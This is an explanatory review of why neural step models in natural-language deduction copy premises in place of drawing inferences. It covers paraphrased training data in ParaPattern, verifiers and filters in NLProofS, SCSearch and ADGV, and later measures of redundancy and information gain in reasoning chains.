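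| Next word | Original probability | Chance at p = 0.7 | Chance at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| let | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| allow | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| enable | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| help | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| make | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.7, the sampling set contains only "let" and "allow", whose probabilities add up to 0.75. At p = 0.9, the three most likely words reach only 0.87, so the set also includes "help". The larger set makes the word already in the premise less likely to be chosen, so the paraphrase is more likely to differ from the original. If a sentence has three choices like this one, the chance that all three leave the wording unchanged is about 30% at p = 0.7 and 16% at p = 0.9.

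At p = 0.99, the set grows to include "stop". The premise might then become "Cryptographic systems stop people exchanging messages securely", but the conclusion would still be that RSA lets people do so. Training on that example would teach the model to draw conclusions that contradict the premise.

Using more paraphrases per example weakens the template's influence because a smaller share of the training set keeps the template's wording. That share is half with one paraphrase, a third with two and a sixth with five. More paraphrases also raise the share of examples that may contain a paraphraser's mistake.

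Bostrom and colleagues chose two paraphrases at p = 0.9 after preliminary experiments. With a lower p, or only one paraphrase, the model copied more often when the input did not fit the template. With a higher p, or more paraphrases, its inferences became inconsistent. Both results fit the arithmetic above, but the paper gives no figures for either, so it is unclear how steep the trade-off is or whether p = 0.85 would have worked as well. The best setting also depends on the paraphraser, since one that assigned less probability to words like "stop" could use a higher p safely.

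This p applies to the paraphraser while it prepares the training data. A developer can also use nucleus sampling later, when the trained step model writes a conclusion, but changing p then doesn't change what the model has learned. Suppose a step model gives "Cryptographic" a probability of 0.95 as its first word and "RSA" a probability of 0.03. At p = 0.9, it can only start with "Cryptographic". Even at p = 1, which keeps every word, it will start with "RSA" only about 3% of the time, and will sometimes start with a word that makes no sense.

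The 2021 results suggest that resampling would not have helped the pattern-only model much. Its BLEURT scores are averages over ten outputs per example, and in every condition the standard deviation between samples rounds to zero. Its outputs must have been nearly the same each time, even on the double-mismatch items, where 93% of its outputs failed. ParaPattern's scores varied more.

### What else could explain the improvement

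Adding paraphrases made premises and conclusions share fewer words, introduced new sentence structures, added noise and enlarged the training set. Any of these changes could have reduced copying.

The simplest alternative explanation is the larger training set. Each model made one pass through its data in batches of 16, so the pattern-only substitution model trained for about 2,750 steps. If paraphrasing tripled the data, ParaPattern trained for about 8,250. The paper describes no control for this difference.

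Extra training steps are unlikely to account for most of the gap. The pattern-only model had a reference perplexity of 1.01 on new control items, so it had already learned its template almost perfectly, and more examples of the same kind would have helped little. A second pass through the data also led to overfitting, and the ProofWriter model performed very poorly despite training for about as many steps as ParaPattern. A direct comparison is still needed. A simple one would train one model on a third of the Wikipedia sentences, with two paraphrases added to each example, and another on the full set of 44,000 template examples, so that both models train for the same number of steps.

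The word-overlap explanation also has a weakness. If overlap in the training data had taught the pattern-only model to copy in general, it should have copied on the control items, where overlap was just as high, but all its conclusions there were valid. The model had evidently learned an operation that worked as long as the input had the expected form.

That operation may have been to copy the general premise and replace its subject with the subject of the "X is a Y" sentence. This gives the right answer on control items. When "RSA is a cryptographic system" becomes "Dominant cryptographic systems include RSA", the model cannot find the replacement subject, so it only copies the premise. This would also explain why the identity-phrase mismatch led to fewer valid conclusions than the linking-phrase mismatch, which left the "X is a Y" sentence intact and 53% of the conclusions valid. With only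 15 items in each condition, though, the order of the two could be due to chance.

On this account, paraphrasing helps mainly by showing the model many forms of the identity premise, as when "Hibiscus tea is a herbal tea" is reworded with "is called". Reducing the word overlap between the general premise and the conclusion would be a secondary benefit. An experiment could separate the two effects by rewording the general premise before template expansion instead of after it. The conclusion would then inherit the new wording, so the training data would be more varied but have just as much overlap. If a model trained on this data still avoided copying, coverage would be the main cause.

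Researchers could also test the role of noise by replacing random words in the premises without otherwise rewording them. If this reduced copying as much as paraphrasing did, robustness to damaged input would explain the improvement better than varied wording would.

### Later experiments on paraphrasing and diversity

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do control the amount of training, though none of them counts copied premises. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on 36 new documents, including legal opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each original with cycling through the original and nine paraphrases, and gave both models the same number of tokens. In a set-up close to the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrases made almost no difference:

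| Training text | Questions on stated facts | Questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same plus blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers | 40.3% | 49.2% |

The texts in the last row explain the same material in other ways instead of restating it sentence by sentence, and they helped most with questions that require an inference. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases do help when batches are small. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrasing raised the memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, so results vary greatly with the set-up. ParaPattern used small batches, and its paraphrases were meant to teach an operation that works under many wordings, whereas the OLMo models had to remember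 what a document said.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept a question-answering dataset at a fixed size and replaced some of its generated questions with paraphrases of others. The more they replaced, the less diverse the data became and the higher the trained models' loss on real test questions. This suggests that new source sentences are more useful than rewordings for training step models, when both are available. But new sentences retrieved with the same grammatical patterns would all pass through the same template, so they would add topics but not the structures that the pattern-only model lacked.

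The number of training steps can matter as much as the variety of the examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on worked reasoning, keeping the number of updates constant. Repeating a smaller set of examples gave better results than a single pass through a larger one on two mathematics competitions and a set of hard science questions. Bostrom and colleagues found the opposite with BART, where a second pass did harm. Their result from one small model is therefore weak evidence that repeating the template examples could never have helped.

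*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) has a design that would suit ParaPattern well. It trains copies of one model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, always for 140 updates of 32 examples. One copy is trained on the same solution to each of 579 problems about eight times. Another is trained on the same problems equally often, but with a new solution text each time. The paper finds that repeating solutions makes the training fragile, meaning that its benefits are easily lost when the model later trains on something else. An equivalent test for step models would repeat the template premises in one condition and reword them each time in the other. The mathematics result cannot replace that test, because the experiment varies the answers, whereas ParaPattern varies the inputs.

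Two other studies found that variety in the inputs hardly mattered. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports about the same performance whether a fixed total of 50 worked solutions came from 10, 25 or 50 different problems. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), a dataset of 40,000 sentences gave an overall quality score of 43.8 when built from 20,000 different sets of concepts and 43.4 when built from 5,000. Both studies tested on tasks similar in form to the training data. The pattern-only model also looked excellent under those conditions, and its weakness appeared only when the wording changed.

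Later work broadly agrees that the first few paraphrases matter most. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) taught a Llama model facts about companies and found that accuracy rose with each added paraphrase but began to level off at about three. Each paraphrase also enlarged the training set, so the rise is ambiguous in the same way as ParaPattern's. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) got its best results on text classification with five to eight generated sentences per original. With fewer, the data lacked variety. The paper's explanation for the decline beyond eight is that the paraphraser strays from the original meaning, so the label no longer fits. Bostrom and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2021 but found a lower optimum. The difference may be due to a newer paraphraser that makes fewer mistakes, or to the task, since a classification label often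 stays correct after a change of detail that would invalidate a deduction.

### Building variety into the templates

Developers can also widen coverage by writing more templates. Bostrom and colleagues rejected this in 2021 because writing enough variants by hand would take too much work. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates deductions in formal logic and picks an English wording for each formula at random. For example, an implication can appear as "If F, then G", "F leads to G" or "F results in G". Each formula has between 10 and 100 possible wordings, compared with only a few in RuleTaker, and the vocabulary has about 100,000 words, compared with at most 100 in RuleTaker.

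The ablation with BART supports the argument for this variety, which is that a model that has seen only a few expressions may learn to react only to those. Training on the corpus improved LLaMA-3.1-70B by up to 30 points on logic benchmarks, so synthetic deductions can still help models hundreds of times larger than BART. The corpus also gave larger gains than RuleTaker and other synthetic corpora, but it differs from them in its distractors and rules of inference as well as its wording, so its lead over RuleTaker doesn't measure what the extra wordings contributed. Morishita and colleagues built a version with a single wording per formula to isolate that factor. However, their tests measure success on reasoning tasks, and reduced premise copying would be only one possible reason for a better score.

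In every template-based design, the logical form of each sentence is known, so a new wording is as reliable as its template. A paraphraser offers no such guarantee, as the bing tea example shows, but it can produce wordings that nobody thought to write down.

Test data need the same variety. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) notes that logic benchmarks often use identical words each time a concept recurs, which hides any trouble a model has with synonyms. It rewords the problems at the word, phrase and sentence levels while preserving their logic. The linking-phrase mismatch in the 2021 perturbation set did this on a small scale, by pairing "cryptographic system" with "encryption protocols". On control items alone, the pattern-only model would have scored 100% and ParaPattern 96%, and the paraphrases would have appeared to give no benefit.

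## Mixed training sources, negative examples and filters

Paraphrasing changes a step model's training examples. The proof systems of 2022 added other measures against bad steps. METGEN and SCSearch trained their step models on synthetic steps and then on human-written ones, which can change what the models write. NLProofS trained a verifier to reject copied premises, and other systems discard repeated output. Verifiers and filters don't change the step model, so they can remove a copied premise but cannot supply the missing inference.

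### Synthetic and human-written steps

Hong and colleagues gave METGEN separate modules for substitution, if-then rules and conjunction, which merges the details of two sentences. Each has a deductive version, which draws a conclusion, and an abductive version, which takes a conclusion and one premise and proposes the other premise. They trained the modules for one pass on Wikipedia sentences processed by the ParaPattern method, including its paraphrased premises, and then on roughly 4,000 steps from EntailmentBank. They also tried each source alone:

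| Training data | Step accuracy | Proof trees fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 43.6% | 23.5% |
| EntailmentBank only | 79.5% | 27.8% |
| Synthetic, then EntailmentBank | 81.0% | 28.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the synthetic data, which added just 1.5 points. Accuracy was measured on 275 labelled steps, so if each step counts once, the gain is about four steps. Even if the two versions differed on those four steps alone, all four would favour the same version by chance one time in eight. When a single model handled all the kinds of inference, the gain was 0.3 points. The human-written steps made a much larger difference, which Hong and colleagues attribute to adaptation to the science domain.

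None of this measures copying. Hong and colleagues do not say how they scored step accuracy. When they prepare training data for METGEN's controller, the model that chooses which steps to take and which results to keep, they treat a conclusion as correct if its BLEURT similarity to the reference exceeds 0.28. Many copies would probably pass this test. If a module copied a premise that closely resembled the reference, the controller would therefore learn to favour the copy.

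The controller compensated for many bad steps. Without EntailmentBank, step accuracy fell by almost half, but the share of fully correct trees fell only from 28.0% to 23.5%.

Some of the synthetic data could encourage near-copies. About 443,000 of the 564,000 sentences are for conjunction. In one example, the premises are "Aman is an Indian anti-war movie" and "Aman is directed by Mohan Kumar", and the conclusion is the first premise followed by "directed by Mohan Kumar". Paraphrasing the premises reduces this overlap, but a model that copies one premise and adds a phrase is still close to the right answer.

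SCSearch provides a cleaner test of substitution data. Bostrom and colleagues trained its step model, a 3-billion-parameter T5, on about 120,000 ParaPattern substitution examples and then on 2,762 EntailmentBank steps. A second version skipped the ParaPattern stage but used the same search procedure and the same model for ranking pairs of statements. The comparison therefore isolates the combined effect of the ParaPattern data and the extra training time.

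Annotators accepted 82.3% of the full system's steps and 74.0% of the other version's. With 100 steps from each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +20 points, so these judgments alone do not establish an improvement. The full system also proved more of the goals, 48.8% against 45.0% when the input held only the necessary premises and 52.9% against 47.4% with distractors. These are averages over ten runs that differed only in the random sampling of conclusions, so they do not show how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

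A copy could count as valid in this evaluation. If the annotators accepted copies, replacing a copy with a real inference would not have raised the score, so the 8.3-point gain must have come from fewer unsupported conclusions. The share of goals proved is slightly more informative about copying, because each search allows only 20 steps and a copy wastes one, but so does any other useless step.

Both systems finish their training on EntailmentBank, where many conclusions differ from a premise by only a few words. This last stage could restore some of the copying that paraphrased data had reduced. Neither paper counts copies before and after this stage, which would show whether copying increased.

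### Copied premises as negative examples

A verifier needs examples of bad steps, and a collection of correct proofs contains none. Yang and colleagues made them automatically by altering the good steps in EntailmentBank. Applied to the RSA premises, their method would produce training examples like these:

| Change | Premises | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | RSA is a cryptographic system. Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely. | RSA lets people exchange messages securely. | Valid |
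| Premise removed | RSA is a cryptographic system. | RSA lets people exchange messages securely. | Invalid |
| Premise replaced by a distractor | RSA is a cryptographic system. Cryptographic systems use secret keys. | RSA lets people exchange messages securely. | Invalid |
| Premise copied as conclusion | RSA is a cryptographic system. Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely. | Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely. | Invalid |

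Distractors are found by searching the other available facts for one with similar words. For RuleTaker, the synthetic dataset, the conclusion is negated instead of a premise being copied.

Without the copied examples, the verifier would have little basis for rejecting a copy. The second and third rows train it to check that the premises support the conclusion, and a copied premise always passes that check. The copied examples train it to check that the conclusion is also new. Both faults get the label "invalid", so a low score does not show whether a step is false or merely redundant. Some labels are also debatable, since a reader who knows what RSA is might accept the step in the second row.

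The verifier is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that reads text and classifies it. It receives the premises in random order with the conclusion and outputs a score from 0 to 1. NLProofS averages this with the prover's score, which reflects how probable the step model found the step:

step score = (verifier score + prover score) / 2

Suppose the prover scores a near-copy at 0.9 and the correct conclusion at 0.4, while the verifier scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. The correct conclusion is selected because its average is 0.65 and the near-copy's is 0.5. If the verifier scored the near-copy at 0.5, the near-copy's average would be 0.7 and it would be selected instead.

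A proof receives the score of its lowest-scoring step. A proof with steps scoring 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.65, and adding strong steps cannot raise that. The search starts from the proof that the step model generates unaided, tries several continuations of partial proofs, and keeps a change only if it improves a score. Because there is no minimum score, a copied step in the first proof stays unless the step model also generates something better.

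The search also guards against copying by storing each sentence only once, giving every supplied fact the maximum score of 1, and ignoring any step that fails to raise the score of a sentence it already holds. A step whose conclusion repeats a supplied fact exactly therefore changes nothing, whatever score the verifier gives it. The verifier matters more for near-copies such as "Plants trees increases the amount of trees in an environment", but the examples of copying in its training data are all verbatim, so it could have learned to look for exact matches, which would not help with near-copies.

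To check the results by hand, Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each of three systems as valid or invalid:

| System | Valid steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 43% | 34–53% |
| NLProofS without verifier-guided search | 65% | 55–74% |
| NLProofS | 77% | 68–84% |

The rise from 43% to 65% reflects several changes. NLProofS writes proofs one step at a time, and its implementation also differs from EntailmentWriter's. When Yang and colleagues reimplemented whole-proof generation in their own code, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 20.9% to 27.1%, even without generating the steps separately. The further rise to 77% reflects the combined effect of search and the verifier, and its interval, from about −1 to +25 points, just includes zero.

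The paper does not separate copies from other errors among the invalid steps. Its examples of invalid steps include a copied premise, which suggests that the annotators rejected copies. But it also describes the evaluation as similar to SCSearch's, and the question used there would count copies as valid. The 77% cannot serve as a limit on copying until it is clear whether the annotators rejected copies.

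Yang and colleagues also do not report results for a verifier trained without the copied premises, so the contribution of those examples is unknown. Removing the verifier's score lowered the share of fully correct proofs from 33.3% to 31.9%, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs, so the effect of one type of negative example would be hard to detect on that measure. Counting copies directly, with and without those examples in the verifier's training data, would be a better test.

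Another experiment in the paper suggests that better verification alone would have limited value. On the validation questions, Yang and colleagues let the verifier see the reference proof, so that it always gave the reference steps a score of 1. The share of fully correct proofs rose by 0.8 points. When they instead added the reference steps to the prover's suggestions, it rose by 29.2 points. Making both changes added a further 8.9 points. The main problem was that the prover seldom proposed the right step, which a verifier cannot correct.

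The step model itself could also be trained on negative examples. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this for SCSearch, to make its conclusions more cautious when two premises do not belong together, but do not try it.

### Removing duplicates

The filter that needs the least compute compares each new conclusion with a list of sentences already seen. In SCSearch the list starts empty, so the filter misses the first copy of a premise. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* describes a later system, ADGV, that catches this copy by putting the premises on the list at the start. A separate check removes any output copied directly from the inputs to that step.

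ADGV, which Zayne Sprague and colleagues built to find premises missing from an argument, samples up to ten conclusions for each pair of statements, so the filter can discard copies and keep other samples. If each of ten samples independently has a 50% chance of being a copy, at least one will differ from the premise 99.9% of the time. If the chance of copying is 95%, at least one will differ only 40% of the time. Duplicate removal therefore works best with a step model that copies only some of the time. Even then, a sentence that differs from the premise may still be a reworded copy or an invalid conclusion.

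The filter misses rewordings that keep the same content. Sprague and colleagues found that ADGV commonly failed by recombining premises and earlier conclusions into deeper and deeper proofs that restated the same information in slightly different words. They tried to prevent this with a rule against combining statements that share a recent ancestor. The rule checks one step back, and checking further back did not help. Removing every restatement could also hurt the search. They found that small changes in wording sometimes helped it, because its scoring models gave higher scores to particular phrasings.

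### The round-trip check

ADGV also checks whether a step works in reverse. Given a conclusion and one premise, an abductive model generates a version of the other premise. The system does this once for each premise and accepts the conclusion only if both generated premises are close enough to the originals.

For the correct RSA conclusion, the two tests are:

- From "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely" and "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", recover "RSA is a cryptographic system".
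- From "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", recover "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely".

A good abductive model has a fair chance of recovering each premise from the conclusion and the other premise, because the conclusion contains information from both. If the step model has copied the second premise as its conclusion, recovering that premise is trivial. But to recover the first, the abductive model receives "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely" twice, and neither copy mentions RSA. It might write "AES is a cryptographic system", which names a different encryption method, or something unrelated, so the copied premise should fail this test. A copy of the first premise should also fail, because the model would have to recover a statement about messages from two copies of a sentence about RSA.

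To compare a reconstruction with the original, the system combines word overlap, r, with the probability e, according to an entailment model, that the reconstruction entails the original:

score = 2re / (r + e)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are high. "AES is a cryptographic system" shares four of its five words with the RSA premise, so r is 0.8, and word overlap alone would have given this wrong reconstruction a high score. If e is 0.02, the harmonic mean is only 0.04.

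The round-trip check should also catch reworded copies, which an exact-match filter would miss, because rewording the sentence about messages would still not introduce RSA. But a model can sometimes predict a missing premise without evidence. Sprague and colleagues trained a separate model to write missing premises. It recovered 56% of them when given the argument's goal and 32% without it, even though the input without the goal should not have been enough. Given only that planets are celestial objects and that Earth is in the Milky Way, it correctly supplied "Earth is a kind of planet". If the unused premise is this predictable, a copied conclusion might pass the check.

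The check can also reject valid, new conclusions, because they may not contain enough information to recover the premise. "RSA lets people exchange messages securely" does not entail that all cryptographic systems do so, so the abductive model has to generalise from one case to recover that premise. Similarly, the model could be given the fact that planting trees increases the amount of trees and the conclusion that planting trees decreases soil erosion. It could reasonably propose that trees reduce erosion, but the system might reject the inference because the proposal omits the roots mentioned in the original premise.

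Sprague and colleagues tested ADGV's filters together. In samples of 50 steps drawn from everything the search examined, 40.4% of steps were valid without the filters and 72.5% with them. The filters evidently remove many bad steps, but they also reduced the share of missing premises recovered from full EntailmentBank trees from 39% to 14%. The annotators judged abductive steps, though, and Sprague and colleagues did not count copied conclusions or test the filters one at a time. The case for using round-trip checking to reduce premise copying is therefore based on how the check works rather than on measured copying rates.

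ADGV can also miss a related failure when it reasons backwards. For these abductive steps, the check is reversed and tests whether the old and new premises together produce the conclusion. In one case, the premise was that a substance is highly reflective, conducts electricity and has a high melting point, and the conclusion was that it has a high melting point. The abductive model proposed the new premise that the substance is highly reflective and conducts electricity. This passed the check, although the original premise alone entails the conclusion. Sprague and colleagues suggest refusing to combine a premise with a conclusion it already entails, which would apply the novelty condition directly.

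### Newer filters and penalties

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies similar ideas to larger models that write out many steps before answering. It measures many kinds of repetition, not only premise copying.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, filter a model's reasoning steps without changing the model. The model proposes several next steps at each point, and the filter rejects any whose conclusion shares too many three-word sequences with an earlier conclusion. With Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the score on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, from 84 to 92 correct answers out of 204 (41.18% to 45.10%). It added five correct answers on a broader set of 280 questions. The complete method, which also favours steps that draw on neglected earlier ones, produced far fewer repeated conclusions. Some of that reduction is expected,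 because the count of repetitions uses the same kind of word overlap as the filter. The filter compares conclusions only with earlier steps, so, like SCSearch, it misses the first restatement of a fact from the question.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) extends the idea of manufactured negative examples to reworded text. It uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite useful reasoning steps as natural-sounding ones that make no new progress. These steps help train a detector that ends a model's reasoning once it stops adding anything. Averaged over two models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.3 points with the trained detector and fell by 3.1 to 3.7 points with the same detector before this training. The untrained detector also cut more of the reasoning, about 42% against 28%, so some of its loss may come from stopping too often. NLProofS has no comparison of results before and after training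 on manufactured negatives.

Changing the generator is possible too. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to discourage text that makes little progress. Their definition of such text includes restated premises. They divide the reasoning before the first correct answer into overlapping windows and measure the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring windows, s. A correct answer then has its reward multiplied by

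1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.7)))

The multiplier is about 0.98 when s is 0.5, exactly 0.5 when s is 0.7, and 0.12 when s is 0.8. A second multiplier penalises text after the correct answer. A wrong answer scores zero, however short it is.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results depended on the difficulty of the mathematics:

| Test | Similarity before | Similarity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
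|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.700 | 0.518 | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 0.781 | 0.587 | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| AIME24 (a difficult competition) | 0.778 | 0.774 | 52.3% | 53.2% |

Repetition fell substantially on the easier tests but hardly changed on the hardest. When Zhen and colleagues pushed the similarity lower in a further experiment, accuracy dropped, most of all on AIME24. They suggest the penalty had begun to remove connecting steps the model needed. Cutting text after the correct answer did little harm.

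This is the best evidence here that a penalty can change how much a model repeats itself, although the similarity score used to measure success is the same one that training penalised. The score does not distinguish a restated premise from a restated calculation, and it can miss repetition in different words. For a single-step model, penalising similarity to the premises would also penalise words that the correct conclusion must contain.

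## Repeated premises in longer chains of reasoning

A step model that repeats a premise has failed at its only task. In a longer chain, though, repeating a premise can be good practice. People often write out a given fact just before using it, and so do reasoning models, which are language models trained to write many intermediate steps before answering. Whether the repetition is a failure depends on how later steps use it.

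### Restating, replacing and assuming

Suppose a model has to show that RSA is useful to banks. Its premises are that RSA is a cryptographic system, that cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely, and that anything that lets people exchange messages securely is useful to banks. Here are three ways it might proceed:

| | Restates a premise to use it | Repeats a premise instead of inferring | Assumes the conclusion |
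|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely. | RSA is a cryptographic system. | RSA is useful to banks. |
| Step 2 | RSA is one of them, so RSA lets people exchange messages securely. | So cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely. | So RSA must let people exchange messages securely. |
| Step 3 | So RSA is useful to banks. | So RSA is useful to banks. | So RSA is useful to banks. |

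The left-hand chain opens with a verbatim copy of a premise, but step 2 combines it with another premise. The middle chain is an example of premise copying because it uses "so" to present a copy as a conclusion and never states that RSA lets people exchange messages securely. The right-hand chain is circular. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines circular reasoning as using the desired conclusion, or an equivalent statement, as an explicit or hidden premise. A model may rely on a premise because the problem supplies it, but the problem does not supply the goal as a fact.

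All three chains end with the right answer, so a program that checks only the answer would give them the same mark. Deleting steps doesn't distinguish the first two chains either, because the premises are still in the prompt and removing either copy loses nothing. A better test is whether each conclusion follows from earlier statements by one simple inference. Step 3 of the middle chain fails this test because it needs two inferences.

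Copying a premise does less damage in a chain of reasoning than in a proof tree, where an intermediate conclusion replaces the premises beneath it. A reasoning model can still read the prompt and everything it has written. After the copy in the middle chain, it can make both inferences in one step, although that step might be too difficult in a harder problem.

The word "circular" has other meanings in this literature. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses it for reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that gets stuck repeating the same text. Neither kind has to involve the conclusion to be proved.

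### Scoring a step for new information

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, agree only in a narrow technical sense with the common claim that deduction adds no information because the premises already settle the conclusion. They point out that mathematicians only suspected Fermat's last theorem was true before Andrew Wiles proved it. A measure of new information therefore has to be relative to a reader who can't see every consequence of the premises at once.

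Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, use a language model as that reader. Their information gain is how much a step helps the reader predict the chain's final answer. In simplified form, with logarithms to base 2:

gain of step i = log p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log p(answer | steps 1 to i−1)

Of the published measures discussed here, this comes closest to detecting premise copying, but it needs one change. The formula gives the reader the earlier steps and not the premises, so a premise counts as new the first time the model repeats it. Suppose the chain so far consists of "RSA is a cryptographic system", and the next step is either a copy of the premise about cryptographic systems or the inference about RSA. The reader might assign these probabilities to the answer that RSA is useful to banks:

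| What the reader sees | Before the step | After the copy | Gain | After the inference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 bits | 0.40 | 3 bits |
| Earlier steps and all premises | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 bits | 0.80 | 1 bit |

When the reader can already see the premises, copying one does not make the answer more probable, but an inference still does. The size of the gain depends on the reader. A stronger reader might give the answer a probability of 0.98 from the premises alone and 0.99 after the inference. That gain is only about 0.015 bits, so the inference would be hard to tell from a copy.

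A circular step can score very well on this measure, because stating the answer makes it easy to predict. ReCEval's separate correctness checks would not necessarily catch the problem. One tests whether a step's conclusion follows from the premises stated within that step, and every statement follows from itself. The other tests only whether the conclusion contradicts earlier statements or the input.

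An older set of scores has a similar blind spot for copied premises. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, measure repetition by comparing each step with the steps before it, and not with the source text. One of their other scores, "faithfulness", actually favours copies. For each step, it finds the most similar source sentence and calculates

(1 + cosine similarity) / 2

and then averages over the steps. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical sentences, so a copied premise scores a perfect 1. A new conclusion with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest premise scores 0.9. If a chain copied ten different premises once each, its faithfulness would be perfect, and the repetition scores would penalise it only to the extent that the premises resembled one another.

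Prasad and colleagues compared the two approaches on EntailmentBank chains into which they had inserted errors. They rated each approach by Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when a score perfectly separates flawed chains from sound ones and 0 when the score is unrelated to whether a chain is flawed.

| Planted error | ReCEval information gain | Best ROSCOE score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | 0.66 | 0.83 |
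| Paraphrase of a step | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Direct comparison of sentences works better for exact repeats, while information gain has a small advantage on paraphrases and a larger one on irrelevant sentences. These planted errors affected intermediate conclusions, so the results don't show how well either score finds copied premises. Information gain also produces false alarms. In the development data, 27.3% of the original, sound chains had at least one step with no positive gain, which counted as uninformative, compared with 63.6% of the chains with a verbatim repeat.

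Song and colleagues tested process reward models, which score reasoning step by step, and general models prompted to do the same. They had GPT-4o insert errors into correct mathematics solutions, with 758 test cases each for redundancy and circular logic. On a scale where random guessing scores about 50, people scored 80.2 for redundancy and 81.7 for circular logic. The best model, an experimental Gemini 2.0 thinking model, scored 68.5 and 63.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised scorer, reached 73.7 on steps that contradicted established facts but only 50.4, close to random guessing, on redundant ones. These figures measure how well models detect planted flaws, not how often models produce them.

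### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published rate of premise copying for any current model. The rates for BART and T5 cannot be used instead, because those models were much smaller, were trained differently and wrote single conclusions. Newer work measures several kinds of repetition, most of them broader than premise copying.

The closest category to premise copying comes from research on programming. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) labels steps that repeat information explicitly stated in the task as a subtype of redundancy, separate from steps that restate the model's own plan. This label is broader than premise copying because it includes repetition that does not replace an inference.

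*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in 21 models on 896 questions about mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-5 divided each chain of reasoning into steps and identified those with the same meaning. The system then looked for the shortest path through the chain that was still enough to derive the answer, and counted everything off that path as redundant. The table shows some of the results, with repetition given as a share of all links between steps.

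| Model | Redundant steps | Links that mark a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0% | 9.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 68.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86.5% | 15.0% |

Repetition accounts for less than half of the redundancy. The rest includes checks of earlier results and abandoned approaches, which may have helped the model even though the final derivation doesn't need them. Repeats are counted between steps, so the first copy of a premise would not count as one. Comparisons between companies are also uncertain because the text available for analysis seems to have differed in kind. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4,160 tokens in 10.7 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 450 tokens in 21.8 steps.

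Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define redundancy as the share of steps that can be cut from the end of a correct chain without changing the answer. They stopped four models after each step and made them answer. If the answer first becomes correct after step k of N, redundancy is 1 − k/N, so a 20-step chain that could have stopped after step 2 is 90% redundant. Across 1,880 correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, average redundancy ranged from 61.3% for R1-Distill-7B on the competition problems to 92.5% for QwQ-32B on the school problems.

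The smallest k is 1, so this measure never counts the first step as redundant, even if it only restates the question. It counts a new and valid inference as redundant if the model could already answer before that step. There was also no test with all the reasoning removed. Some of these problems may have been easy enough for the models to answer directly, and if so, the high figures are weak evidence about the content of the later steps.

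Zhen and colleagues split chains of reasoning at the first correct answer, which helps distinguish two kinds of repetition. A premise copied in place of a needed inference would normally appear before that answer, while repetition after it is a failure to stop.

*Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* reports that Llama-3.2-3B repeated its conclusions most on deductive tasks. It attributes this to the similar wording of the facts in such tasks, which makes the model lose track of its progress. Step models copied premises under similar conditions, but this paper counts repeated conclusions, not repeated premises.

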